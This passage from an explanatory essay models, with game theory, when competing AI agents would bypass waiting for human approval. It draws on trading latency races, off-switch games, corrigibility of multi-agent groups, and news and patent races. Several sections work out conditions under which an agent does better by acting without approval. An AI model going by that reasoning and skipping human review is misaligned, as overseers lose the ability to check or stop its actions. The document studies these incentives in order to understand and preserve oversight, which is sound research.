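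These small sums amount to a charge of about 0.005% on trading, or 50 pounds on a trade of 1 million. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing the races, for example with batch auctions, would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%. They estimate that the races are worth about 5 billion dollars a year in stock markets worldwide, with a range of 2.3 to 8.4 billion depending on how close together two orders must be to count as a race. They extrapolated the global figure from nine weeks of data on one exchange, so it is much less certain than the British results.

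The 5 billion is what firms can win, and the message data do not show how much of it they spend trying to win. Some of it pays for microwave links, specialized hardware and space next to the exchange. If firms competed as equals, as in Posner's example, they would spend the full 5 billion. But six firms won 82% of the races and accounted for 87% of the losses, so they mostly race each other and may keep a good part of the prize as profit. Firms outside this group accepted only about 20% of the outdated offers but had posted 58% of them.

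### Newer measurements

No study since then has matched the London data. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examines orders that reach the Chicago exchange CME within microseconds of each other. Races are the leading explanation for the close timing, but the public data don't include the failed attempts that would confirm it.

Reaction times have continued to fall. According to the consultancy Celent, the trading firm Mosaic Finance found in data from the owner of the German exchange Eurex that the fastest participants had gone from 20 nanoseconds to 2 in three years. Light travels only about 60 centimetres in that time. Mosaic concluded that somebody was gaming the system and took the matter to court. The disputed technique is a form of speculative triggering, in which a firm starts sending an order before it knows whether it wants to trade and makes the message invalid if it doesn't.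 Eurex said the practice was within its rules as long as it did not set off the exchange's monitoring. Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* reported that a rule change scheduled for 20 April 2026 would in effect ban the technique.

The prize can shrink over time. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) measures a type of cryptocurrency arbitrage carried out in two quick steps. On the exchange Binance, the most common delay between the steps fell from 70–80 milliseconds to under 10, barely enough time for a message to travel to the exchange and back. Profits per two-step sequence also fell, possibly because more traders competed for the same opportunities.

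Some markets now sell the right to be first, so that the money goes to the market's operator instead of to suppliers of faster equipment. The reasoning, explained in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025), is that racing traders spend heavily on speed and clog the system with redundant orders. Since April 2025, traders on the blockchain network Arbitrum have been able to bid for an express lane. *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (2025) covers its first year, with 494,608 auctions and more than 48 million transactions. Three firms won 99.74% of the auctions. Two of them increasingly bought access through the third instead of bidding themselves, which reduced the network's revenue. Nearly one in three express-lane transactions still failed.

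## Does a rival that skips approval push an agent towards ever shorter waits?

In the ten-hour example, every hour of checks adds something, so an agent that shortens its wait still keeps part of the benefit. But an agent waiting for a person's approval learns nothing until the person replies. Waiting only part of the time may therefore be useless, and competition may lead the agent to skip the wait entirely instead of shortening it.

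### A race between the reply and the rival

This made-up model combines the off-switch game with a race. An agent asks its human to approve an action. The human replies at a constant hazard rate h, so a human who takes 4 minutes on average has h = 1/4 per minute. A rival that skips approval acts at a constant rate k. The follower payoff is zero. As in the earlier example, the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3.

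Acting at once yields 4. Waiting yields 7 on average if the reply comes before the rival acts, and nothing otherwise. The reply comes first with probability h/(h + k), so waiting is better when

7h / (h + k) > 4, or k < 0.75h.

When the human takes 4 minutes on average to reply, the agent should wait if the rival takes more than about 5.3 minutes on average to act. The reply comes first 71% of the time against a rival that averages 10 minutes, which makes waiting worth 5, but only 20% of the time against one that averages 1 minute, which makes waiting worth 1.4.

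For any distribution of the action's value U, the condition is

k < h × E[loss avoided] / E[U],

where E[U] is what acting at once yields on average and E[loss avoided] is the average loss that the human's veto prevents, which is 3 in the example. The formula applies when E[U] is positive. In that case the loss avoided is the same as the value of approval, as a theorem by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues implies. If E[U] is negative, the agent would rather do nothing than act without approval, so even a very fast rival gives it no reason to skip the human. Competition threatens approval only for actions that already look good.

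A rival that skips approval gives the agent the strongest reason to skip it too when an action looks best. The table shows how slow the rival has to be for the agent to still wait for approval when the human takes 4 minutes to reply.

| Chance that the action is good | Acting at once yields | Value of approval | Waiting pays if the rival takes more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 4 | 2 minutes |
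| 0.7 | 4 | 3 | 5.3 minutes |
| 0.8 | 6 | 2 | 12 minutes |
| 0.9 | 8 | 1 | 32 minutes |
| 0.95 | 9 | 0.5 | 72 minutes |

An agent that is 95% confident would lose a lot by coming second and gain little from the human's answer, so it should skip approval even if the rival usually takes an hour.

Errors by the human also make the agent less patient. If the human is right only 90% of the time, waiting is better only when the rival takes more than 8 minutes, rather than 5.3. A reward for coming second has the opposite effect. If it were worth 2, waiting would be better against any rival that took more than 2.7 minutes.

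### Why a compromise doesn't help

In this model, waiting two minutes for a reply and then acting if none comes is never the best plan. After two minutes of silence, neither the reply nor the rival's action is any closer than it was at the start. If waiting was the better choice then, it still is. Otherwise, the agent should have acted immediately.

The payoffs confirm this. Against the 10-minute rival, the compromise is worth 4.5, less than the 5 from waiting for the reply. Against the 1-minute rival, it is worth 1.6, less than the 4 from acting at once. As the rival gets faster, the agent's best plan is therefore to wait for the human however long it takes, until the rival's average time falls below 5.3 minutes and the best plan becomes acting at once.

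This result depends on the rates being constant. Suppose instead that the rival is still comparing offers and becomes more likely to buy with every minute. The agent should then wait while the rival's current rate is below 0.75h and act once it rises above that. If the rate starts at zero and reaches 0.75h after six minutes, the agent waits up to six minutes for a reply. If the rate grows twice as fast, the agent waits up to three minutes, so a more dangerous rival does shorten the wait gradually in this case.

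Checks that add value steadily have a similar effect. In the ten-hour example, suppose the rival acts at a constant rate and the agent cannot see the rival's progress. The agent should keep checking until the hourly gain of 0.7 equals the expected hourly loss from having to follow instead of lead. The best wait is therefore T1, the hour at which leading becomes as good as following, plus the rival's average time to act, up to a maximum of ten hours. The agent waits 7.3 hours against a rival that takes 3 hours on average, and 5.3 hours against one that takes 1 hour. However fast the rival is, the wait never falls below T1, which is 4.3 hours here, because before then the agent does better by following.

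Approval has no such minimum wait when acting at once is already better than coming second, so the agent can skip the whole check in one step.

### A rival too fast to beat

So far, an agent that skips approval always acts before the rival. In practice, it also needs time to act. Suppose it needs one minute to complete a purchase, whether it starts straight away or after the human approves. The human still takes 4 minutes on average.

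| Rival's average time | Skip approval | Wait for approval | Gain from skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.62 | 4.52 | −0.90 |
| 2 minutes | 2.43 | 1.42 | 1.01 |
| 1 minute | 1.47 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| 30 seconds | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 15 seconds | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The gain from skipping approval is largest when the rival takes between one and two minutes. It is close to zero when the rival takes 15 seconds, because the agent then loses nearly every time whatever it does. If a failed attempt reduced the agent's payoff by even 0.1, perhaps because of a cancelled booking, the agent would do better not to try.

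The pressure to skip approval comes from rivals of roughly the agent's own speed. In the London stock races, firms usually win by millionths of a second. An AI agent that needs several seconds to compose an order would gain almost nothing by skipping approval, because it would still lose nearly all of those races.

An agent that cannot win does best not to race, like the late starter in the patent race of Fudenberg and colleagues. It can still wait for its human's approval at no extra loss, and use the human's judgement on whatever opportunities the faster rival leaves.

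### When both agents have a human to ask

The rival's rate has so far been fixed, but the rival may also be able to choose between asking and acting. Suppose two agents compete for one opportunity. For each, the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, and the two values are independent, perhaps because the agents serve people with different needs. Each agent has its own human, and both humans reply at the same rate. If both agents act at once, a random draw decides which gets the opportunity.

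When both wait, each human is equally likely to reply first:

1. If the agent's own human replies first, the agent gets 7 on average.
2. If the rival's human replies first and approves, the rival takes the opportunity and the agent gets 0.
3. If the rival's human replies first and refuses, which happens 30% of the time, the rival drops out. The agent can then wait for its own human in peace, which is worth 7.

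Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 7 = 4.55. An agent that acted at once against a waiting rival would get 4, so neither agent has a reason to stop waiting.

If the rival acts at once, waiting is worth 0, and acting at once too is worth half of 4, or 2. So when both agents act at once, neither has a reason to start waiting, and this is an equilibrium. Both agents waiting is also an equilibrium, and it gives each of them more than twice as much.

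If an agent believes its rival will wait for approval with probability x, waiting is worth 4.55x and acting without approval is worth 4x + 2(1 − x), so waiting is better only if x is above 0.78. An agent that thinks there is a one in four chance that its rival will skip approval should therefore skip it too, even though both would prefer that neither did.

If an action is good with probability p, mutual waiting is worth 5p(2 − p) to each agent, and acting at once against a waiting rival is worth 20p − 10. Waiting is the better reply to a waiting rival when p is at most √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

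| Chance that the action is good, p | Both wait | Act while the rival waits | Both act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 4.55 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 4.95 | 8 | 4 |

Between p = 0.5 and p = 0.73, both equilibria exist. Above 0.73, only the one without approval remains, because acting is then better whatever the rival does. More confident agents are therefore the first to stop waiting. The agents are in a prisoner's dilemma. At p = 0.8, each would get 4.8 if both waited, but both act and get 3, a loss of 1.8 each. If agents become more reliable over time, approval could disappear from this kind of race while it is still worth something.

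Making both humans equally faster does not change these numbers, because each is still equally likely to reply first. But at p = 0.7, if one human replies in 4 minutes on average and the other takes more than about 6.3 minutes, the agent with the slower human does better by acting at once, and its rival then has no reason to wait either.

In this example, each agent has more reason to check when the other does, but that is not true of every race. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* models two players who can secretly gather information before taking a risky action that is worth more to whoever takes it first. More checking by one player can make the other check more or less, depending on what the players initially believe.

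### News outlets that can report before confirming

The 0.73 limit assumes that an action can be good for one agent and bad for the other, but sometimes both sides face the same unknown fact. *Competition and Errors in Breaking News* (Shahanaghi, 2022) models outlets that have all heard the same story and don't know whether it is true. Each outlet receives confirmation at a constant rate if the story is true, and never if it is false. An outlet may report at any time, with or without confirmation.

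An outlet's payoff from reporting is the size of its audience, minus a penalty if the story turns out to be false. The audience is larger for earlier reports and proportional to the outlet's credibility, which is the audience's belief that the outlet has confirmed the story. The audience cannot see whether an outlet has confirmed a particular report, but it understands the outlets' incentives and judges reports accordingly.

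Let V be the value of a fully credible first report and C the penalty for a false one. Shahanaghi proved that N outlets all wait for confirmation only if C is at least V and the probability that the story is true is no higher than

p* = (C − V) / (C − V/N).

If V is 10 and C is 20, a true report brings +10 and a false one −10, as in the approval example. With two outlets, p* is 2/3, the probability at which reporting an unconfirmed story is worth the same as waiting. Reporting a story that has probability p of being true is worth 20p − 10. If both outlets wait, each has an even chance of confirming a true story first, so waiting is worth 5p to each.

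This limit is lower than 0.73 because neither outlet benefits from the other's caution. When the agents had independent values, one human's refusal left the opportunity open to the other agent. Here, a false story is worthless to both outlets, and a true one attracts both. At p = 0.7, only the agents with independent values can keep waiting.

More competitors lower the limit p* further, to 0.56 with five outlets and towards 0.5 as the number grows. It never falls below 0.5, because publishing an unconfirmed story that is more likely false than true loses money even without competitors. This minimum concerns how doubtful a story has to be before every outlet waits, not how long they wait.

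When p is above p*, each outlet reports unconfirmed stories at random times, at a rate that falls as time passes. The outlets do not all report immediately because, if they planned to report at a particular instant without confirmation, the audience would know that any report at that instant was unconfirmed and would ignore it.

Each outlet becomes more doubtful of a story as time passes without a report, because somebody would probably have confirmed it by then if it were true. Suppose that two outlets are 90% sure of a story at first, and that each takes 4 hours on average to confirm a true story. If neither has reported it after 3 hours, their belief that it is true has fallen to 2/3. From then on, they report only what they have confirmed, however long that takes. Competition therefore makes some reports hasty but does not reduce every wait to zero.

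The audience's reaction also slows the outlets down. When an outlet loses out by being overtaken, a later report has to be more credible than an earlier one, or no outlet would risk waiting. Audiences are then right to trust quick reports less, which makes waiting more attractive. A buying agent gets no comparable reward for waiting, because the ticket is just as valid if nobody checked the purchase.

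Shahanaghi also found that even a monopolist publishes unconfirmed stories if the penalty is smaller than the value of a trusted report. With the value V at 10 and the penalty C at 5, only half of its reports would be confirmed. The monopolist would earn more if it could bind itself to confirm everything, but once the audience trusts it, it gains by publishing without confirmation. A binding rule that requires approval would solve this problem without any change in rivals' behaviour.

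Errors can also spread, because one outlet's report makes the others more confident that the story is true, which can cause a sudden increase in unconfirmed reports. Adding an outlet makes unconfirmed reports more common early on but can make them less common later, since one more competitor's silence is further evidence against the story.

### Researchers who decide when to publish

In the news model, an outlet either has confirmation or it doesn't. A scientific idea usually improves gradually, so a shorter wait becomes possible again. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2015) uses Charles Darwin as an example of the pressure to publish early. Darwin wanted to give a complete account of natural selection, but in 1858 he received a manuscript from Alfred Russel Wallace, realized that he might lose priority, and decided to publish a short sketch instead.

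In their model, each of two researchers has a breakthrough at a random time and keeps it secret until publishing. The idea is worth nothing at first and gains value as the researcher works on it, up to some best date. The first to publish gets the idea's current value, and the other gets nothing.

If breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate λ, each researcher waits for the same length of time m after a breakthrough, where

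L′(m) / L(m) = λ.

The left side is the rate at which the idea gains value, as a share of its current value. The right side is the chance per unit of time that the rival publishes. A new idea's value is small but grows quickly in proportion to its size, so waiting is worth some risk. Later the growth slows, and waiting is no longer worth the same risk.

With more than two researchers, the rates of all the rivals add up. For example, let L(m) = m × e^(−m/12), with m in months, so that an idea is at its best after a year. If each researcher has a breakthrough after a year on average, the formula gives these waits:

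| Number of rivals | Months of work before publishing | Share of the idea's full value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 100% |
| 1 | 6 | 82% |
| 2 | 4 | 65% |
| 5 | 2 | 38% |
| 11 | 1 | 21% |

In this model, competition does produce ever shorter waits. The wait is positive for any given number of rivals, but it can get arbitrarily close to zero because an idea, unlike the purchase in the ten-hour example, is worth more than second place from the moment after the breakthrough.

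When there are only two researchers, secrecy keeps the wait above zero. If both had just had a breakthrough and both knew it, they would publish immediately. When breakthroughs are secret, a researcher who has one may have no active rival, so some delay is worth the risk. Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012), in *Potential competition in preemption games*, likewise found that less of the rent tends to disappear when competitors arrive at secret times.

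Researchers also wait longer when rewards favour the most prestigious journals, because another month of work then raises the payoff by a larger share. Those who have breakthroughs more often than their rivals wait longer too, because they are less likely to be overtaken. Shahanaghi found the same pattern among news outlets, where those that confirm stories faster are also more credible.

Suppose journals get better at refereeing, so that authors gain less by polishing a paper before submission, and breakthroughs also become more frequent. Authors may then submit such immature work that the total time from breakthrough to publication increases. An agent could have a similar reason to submit proposals earlier if a human reviewer repairs weak ones.

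### What rivals can see of each other

In Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, the agent's own work improves the idea at a predictable pace. In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) let progress arrive in random steps. Two firms each develop an innovation in secret and pay for research as long as they continue. Either can end the race by patenting what it has. They showed that in some equilibria, a firm patents once the value of its innovation exceeds a threshold that falls over time.

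In a simplified, made-up case, improvements reach each firm once a year on average, and each adds 1 million dollars on average. Research costs 0.2 million dollars a year, the interest rate is 10%, and the firm that comes second gets nothing.

- A firm without a rival compares the 1 million it expects to gain in a year with the cost of research and the interest it gives up. With an innovation worth x million, it continues as long as 1 is greater than 0.2 + 0.1x, so it patents at 8 million.
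- At the start of a race, each firm knows that the other has nothing yet. An immediate patent by the rival is very unlikely, so the threshold begins just below 8 million.
- As time passes and nobody patents, the rival has probably come close to the threshold. In the long run, each firm expects the other to patent at its very next improvement. Continuing for a year then also puts the whole x at risk, and the firm continues only if 1 is greater than 0.2 + 0.1x + x. The threshold approaches 0.73 million.

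Competition cuts the required value by more than nine tenths, but not to zero. The required value stops falling because even a firm that expects its rival to move at the next improvement can gain from its own next improvement, which may come first. If the innovation is worth very little, the chance of improving first is worth more than the patent.

When firms can see each other's progress, the threshold doesn't fall gradually over years. Hopenhayn and Squintani proved that, under some further conditions, the race ends by the time the two innovations together are worth twice the long-run threshold, or about 1.45 million in the example. It can end much sooner, because a firm that expects its rival to patent now should try to do the same. Secrecy makes both firms more patient, since neither knows whether the other is about to act.

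*Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (Steg, 2018) gives a general reason why openness lowers the players' payoffs so much. If both players can observe the payoffs, they have equal prospects at every stage, and a tie is the worst outcome, then neither can expect more than it would get by choosing the best moment to receive the smaller of the leader and follower payoffs. In the ten-hour example, that smaller payoff is never above 1, so neither agent can expect more than 1, even though the leader payoff is 5 at hour 10.

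The same logic applies to a visible queue of approval requests. If a rival can see that an agent has found an opportunity and is waiting for its human, the rival learns that there is something to take and that it should act now, neither of which it would learn from a hidden request. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest that growing industrial espionage may be one of several reasons American firms have applied for patents more often since the mid-1980s.

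Higher stakes do not always shorten the wait. In the patent example, doubling the value of every innovation raises the long-run threshold, in the original units, from 0.73 to 0.82 million. The prize for acting now doubles, but so does the value of the next improvement, while research costs stay the same. Hopenhayn and Squintani found that stronger patent rights delay patenting in this way when research is expensive compared with developing the finished product, but speed up patenting when development costs more.

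Secrecy doesn't fully remove the loss from racing. If the second firm's payoff doesn't depend on how good the winning patent is, competing firms always patent earlier than they would as a team that shared its information and profits, because each ignores what the other loses when the race ends.

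## Do agents that would each defer alone still defer together?

In the approval race, two agents could both wait or both act, depending on what each expected of the other. The same can happen without a prize to race for. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with a cyber crisis in which two agents each choose once, at the same time, whether to act or wait for a human. The first number in each cell is agent 1's payoff.

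| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 |
| Agent 1 waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 |

If agent 2 waits, agent 1 gets 6 by waiting and 4 by acting. If agent 2 acts, agent 1 gets 2 by waiting and 3 by acting. Each agent does best by copying the other, so both waiting and both acting are equilibria, but each agent gets half as much when both act.

Suppose an agent believes that its rival will wait with probability x. Waiting is then worth 6x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + 4x, and acting is worth 4x + 3(1 − x) = 3 + x. Waiting is at least as good as acting when x is 1/3 or more. The threshold in the approval race was much higher, at 0.78. Against a rival that never waits, waiting lowers the agent's payoff from 3 to 2 and raises the rival's from 3 to 4.

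Neither agent wants to overtake one that is waiting, because it would get 4 instead of the 6 it gets by waiting too. Each acts only out of fear that the other will. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for a hare if they doubt each other. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* uses the stag hunt to model conflict caused by lack of trust, and a different game, chicken, to model preemption.

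### What counts as deferring together

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it allows humans to oversee and stop it. Agrawal and colleagues define an agent as individually corrigible if waiting is at least as good for it as acting or switching itself off, when all other agents have switched themselves off. A group is corrigible if it meets two conditions:

1. Everyone waiting is an equilibrium.
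2. In every equilibrium, waiting is at least as good for each agent as its other options.

The two conditions cover only equilibria in which no agent randomizes. The agents in the cyber crisis meet the first condition but not the second, because both acting is also an equilibrium. A group fails the second condition if it has even one bad equilibrium, however unlikely the agents are to end up in it.

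The second condition also rules out equilibria in which an agent would rather switch itself off than wait. Such an agent poses no threat in a race, so a group can fail the condition without being dangerous.

### Two advertising campaigns

The cyber crisis is a separate illustration. In the general model, several agents answer to one human and share one payoff, but may disagree about its size. The human knows what each action is worth but makes mistakes, and approves an action worth u with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u/β)). When β is 1, the human approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth −1 about 27% of the time.

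If σ and β are both 1, the single-agent limit σ²/2β is 0.5, so an agent on its own waits when the mean of its belief is between −0.5 and 0.5.

With two agents, the model also needs a value for both actions together. A composition function f(u₁, u₂) gives this value, where u₁ and u₂ are the values of the two actions alone. If both agents wait, the human can choose both actions, either one, or neither. If agent 2 acts and agent 1 waits, the human can only decide whether to add action 1.

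In the main example of Agrawal and colleagues, each agent controls one advertising campaign of the same firm. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so that f = 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1, and β is 1. Since 0.48 is below 0.5, each agent would wait if the other had switched itself off. Together, they expect these payoffs:

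| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both agents plan to wait, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff slightly, from 0.39 to 0.41, by launching its campaign instead. Agent 2 then prefers to launch too, which raises its expected payoff from 0.03 to 0.10. Both launching is the only equilibrium in which neither agent randomizes, even though both expect to do much better if both wait.

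Agent 1 launches because waiting would let the human run only campaign 2, which agent 1 expects to lose money. By launching, it secures 40% of the budget for its own campaign. The agents share a goal, but disagreement about how to reach it is enough to make them bypass the human.

### When do values add up?

Two agents that would each defer alone also defer together if the value of both actions is the sum of their separate values, f = u₁ + u₂. In that case, the human's chance of approving one action doesn't depend on the other action. Whatever agent 2 does adds the same amount to agent 1's payoff from acting, waiting or switching off, so it cancels when agent 1 compares these options, and agent 1 prefers the same option it would alone.

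Agrawal and colleagues proved that, with additive values, a group is corrigible exactly when each of its members is. The result holds for any number of agents and doesn't require beliefs to follow a bell curve.

If values don't add up, agent 1 has to consider its marginal contribution, the difference its action makes once agent 2 has acted:

z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂.

When agent 2 acts, agent 1 waits for approval if and only if z passes the test for a lone agent. If beliefs follow a bell curve, the test requires the mean of z to be no further from zero than its variance divided by 2β.

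In the advertising example, agent 1's marginal contribution is 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂, and its mean is 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.384. If the two values are independent, the variance is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, so the limit is 0.16. The mean is above the limit, so agent 1 acts. Agent 2's marginal contribution is 0.6u₂ − 0.6u₁, with a mean of 0.576 and a limit of 0.36, so it acts too. The shared budget makes each agent more confident that its action will help and reduces its uncertainty, and both changes make approval less attractive.

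A small departure from additivity can stop agents that would each defer alone from deferring together. Suppose that taking both actions adds a bonus of 0.15, and that agent 1 expects its own action to be worth 0.4, with a standard deviation of 1. Alone, agent 1 would wait. If agent 2 acts, agent 1's expected marginal contribution rises to 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5, so agent 1 acts too. Agrawal and colleagues report similar failures for many other composition functions and regard additive values as the exception.

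### The role of human error

These failures depend on the human's mistakes. A human who never erred would always choose the best available option, and an agent that waits leaves the human more options. Waiting would then be at least as good as acting for any composition function, whatever the other agent did.

The marginal contributions show how much better the human in the advertising example would have to be for one agent to wait while the other launches its campaign. Agent 2 prefers to wait if β is below 0.625, which means the human approves an action of value 1 more than 83% of the time. Agent 1 prefers to wait only if β is below about 0.42, which means the human approves such an action more than about 92% of the time.

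In the approval race, both humans were always right, and confident agents still acted without waiting for their approval. A more accurate reviewer would therefore help the advertising agents but not agents that lose an opportunity while they wait. Like the single-agent game, the general model leaves out the loss from waiting. It also has no true rivals.

### Defenders and adversaries

Agrawal and colleagues know of one earlier study of the question, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025). In its game, each of two agents can take one of two actions or ask a human which to take. The paper calls the game corrigible only if the only equilibrium is for both agents to ask. This is stricter than the definition above, which allows other equilibria if waiting would be just as good for every agent in them.

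The first case is a pair of industrial robots that are unsure which of two resources the human wants them to process. Each robot's best action does not depend on what the other does, so they cannot interfere with each other. Both become more willing to ask the human as the human becomes more reliable.

In the second case, the robots are unsure whether they are in a game of this kind or one like rock-paper-scissors, where the best action always depends on the other player's. For some beliefs about which game they are in, a robot asks the human less often as the human becomes more reliable. Both robots still ask under a range of beliefs, but a designer could not assume that a more reliable human always makes them more willing to ask.

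In the third case, an agent defends a computer network against an adversary that doesn't know a human is advising the defender. If the human is always right, almost any uncertainty about which action is better gives the defender a reason to ask, and this remains true with several adversaries. If the human answers at random, the defender never gains by asking.

This model comes closest to describing a rival that skips approval, but Dable-Heath and colleagues assume that the human sees the adversary's move before giving advice. The defender therefore loses nothing by waiting. If an attacker could copy more files every minute until the human replied, the defender would have a reason to act alone, which the model leaves out.

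### Which equilibrium would the agents choose?

The cyber crisis fails the group test because of an equilibrium the agents might never play. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) showed how a little uncertainty can decide between two equilibria. Suppose waiting gives an agent an extra payoff θ, whatever the other agent does. If θ is above 1, waiting is always better, and if it is below −2, acting is always better. Between those values, both equilibria exist if everyone knows θ exactly.

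Now let each agent observe θ with a tiny error of its own:

1. Each agent waits if its observation is above some cutoff and acts if it is below.
2. An agent whose observation is exactly at the cutoff considers its rival equally likely to have seen a higher or a lower value, and therefore equally likely to wait or act.
3. At the cutoff, waiting and acting must be worth the same against such a rival. Waiting is worth 4 + θ and acting is worth 3.5, so the cutoff is −0.5.

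In the original game, θ is zero, which is above the cutoff, so both agents wait. Van Damme and Carlsson proved that, as the errors approach zero, players in such two-by-two games choose the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium in which each player's strategy is the best reply to a rival equally likely to choose either action, according to lecture slides from MIT.

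The same test gives a different result for the approval race. When each action is good with probability 0.7, waiting is worth 2.3 against such a rival and acting is worth 3, so both agents would act. Waiting is risk-dominant only if that probability is below √7 − 2, or about 0.65, although mutual waiting remains an equilibrium up to 0.73. The test makes no difference for the advertising agents, because their only equilibrium without randomizing is the bad one.

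People do not reliably follow this theory. In the experiment reported in *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium*, only half the subjects chose the strategy that was both risk-dominant and best for everyone.

A few agents that never wait can also change the outcome if the other agents differ in how much they gain from waiting. An agent that is almost indifferent between waiting and acting will act because of a small risk of meeting a rival that never waits. This makes acting more common, which gives slightly more patient agents a reason to act as well. If all the other agents instead had exactly the payoffs of the cyber crisis, they could keep waiting even if two thirds of their possible rivals always acted.

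Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, studied this spiral between two countries that would both rather not arm. Under some conditions, a small chance that the other country always arms makes an arms race certain. If that chance is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which the countries talk first and almost always avoid the race, even though their messages are not binding and do not directly affect their payoffs. The agents in the off-switch games above cannot communicate, so those models leave out one of the simpler remedies.

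### What changes when the agents can move at different times?

Suppose one agent in the cyber crisis must choose first and the other sees its choice. If the first waits, the second gets 6 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it waits. If the first acts, the second acts too, and both get 3. The first agent therefore waits, and the bad equilibrium, in which both act, disappears.

For the advertising agents, the outcome depends on which agent chooses first. If agent 1 chooses first and commits to waiting, agent 2 waits too, and agent 1 expects 0.39 instead of −0.10. If agent 2 chooses first, it launches its campaign, because if it committed to waiting, agent 1 would launch and agent 2 would expect only 0.03. Both agents then act. Agent 1's commitment also has to be binding, because once agent 2 has chosen to wait, agent 1 would gain by launching.

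Ambrus and Ishii (2015), in *On Asynchronicity of Moves and Coordination*, found a more general effect when two players keep revising their choices at different times. If the players are patient enough and the equilibrium that is best for both is also risk-dominant, they eventually settle on it. In the cyber crisis, mutual waiting is both best for the two players and risk-dominant. However, an agent can revise a decision to wait but usually cannot take back an attack or a purchase, so the result may not apply once somebody has acted.

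Being able to respond also makes waiting safer. Suppose an agent that sees its rival act can stop waiting for approval and act too, but acting late shifts c from its payoff to its rival's, so it gets 3 − c and the rival gets 3 + c. Waiting is then at least as good as acting if the rival waits with probability c/3 or more. With c = 1, this is the original threshold of 1/3. If the agent can respond quickly enough to reduce c to 0.1, the threshold falls to 1/30.

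A slow human has the opposite effect. Suppose the rival has a 10% chance of acting in each round and the agent cannot respond. Acting in the first round is worth 3.9 on average. Waiting n rounds for the human's answer is worth 2 + 4 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 3.91 for seven rounds and 3.72 for eight. The agent should therefore wait if the answer takes at most seven rounds, and otherwise act at once. A rival that waits with probability 0.9 seems very trustworthy in the one-shot game, but the same probability in each round is too low to justify waiting eight rounds.

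Chassang (2007), in *Essays on Coordination, Cooperation, and Learning*, analyzed a timed game with a similar structure. Two partners decide in every period whether to stay or leave, and the partnership ends as soon as one leaves. When each partner observes the partnership's profit with a tiny error, the lowest profit at which they can stay together depends on how much a partner loses by being left behind, even though they almost never leave at different times. That loss doesn't affect the threshold when both know the profit exactly. Small errors guarantee a single equilibrium in the one-shot game, but the timed game can still have several.

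None of these versions of the cyber crisis unravels like the race between Ash and Birch, because an agent that acts just before the human answers gets at most 4, when it could have had 6 a moment later. The crisis would unravel if only one agent could use the approved opportunity. Suppose each agent is equally likely to be the one that gets 6, while the other gets nothing. Each then expects only 3 if both wait. Acting first is worth 4, so each agent has a reason to act just before the answer arrives, and then just before the other does.

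## What does an agent lose by deferring when its rivals do not?

In the cyber crisis, an agent that waits while the other acts gets a payoff of 2 instead of 3. In a preemption game, an agent that defers alone often loses nothing, because racing is worth no more than coming second.

In the ten-hour example, an agent that races gets 1 whether it leads at hour 4.3 or follows. If it never acts first, its rival leads at hour 4.3, and the agent follows and still gets 1. The agent loses nothing by giving up its chance of leading, because leading at that hour is worth no more than following.

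Steg points out that a player can always secure the follower payoff by waiting, as long as that payoff does not fall over time. In the symmetric equilibrium, racing earns no more than the follower payoff because of rent equalization.

If the rival knows the agent will never act first, it no longer has a reason to hurry. It finishes its checks, acts at hour 10 and gets 5.

| The agent | The rival expects it to | First action | Agent gets | Rival gets |
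|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Race | Hour 4.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Defers | Race | Hour 4.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Defers | Defer | Hour 10 | 1 | 5 |

A deferential agent can act first once its human approves, so the rival may not have the full ten hours. If the rival knows that approval will come at hour 8, it acts just before then and gets about 3.6, while the deferential agent still gets 1.

Deferring benefits the agent as well as its rival if the follower's payoff is higher the later the leader adopts. When Ash and Birch race to install the new press, one of them adopts in year 3 and both earn 105. If Birch defers and Ash knows that Birch will not go first, Ash waits until year 5, its best date as leader, and earns 109. Birch earns 107, 2 more than by racing, because Ash takes business from it for two fewer years.

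The same logic applies when profits fluctuate. In *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, Steg (2016) proved that if one firm's investment never helps the other, the follower's payoff does not fall on average before the date when a follower would want to invest. A firm can therefore wait until then without losing anything on average.

### When second place is worth less than racing

The result fails if leading is better than following from the start and a tie is not too bad. In the example of two hospitals that need the same shipment, ordering first is worth 4 and ordering second is worth nothing. If both agents order at once and a draw decides who gets the shipment, each gets 2 on average. An agent that waits for the pharmacist while its rival orders gets nothing, so it gives up 2 by deferring.

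Collisions could remove the advantage of racing. If simultaneous orders blocked each other and each hospital lost 1, each agent would order with probability 4/5 per round, by the formula for α. The expected payoff from racing would then be zero, so an agent would again lose nothing by deferring.

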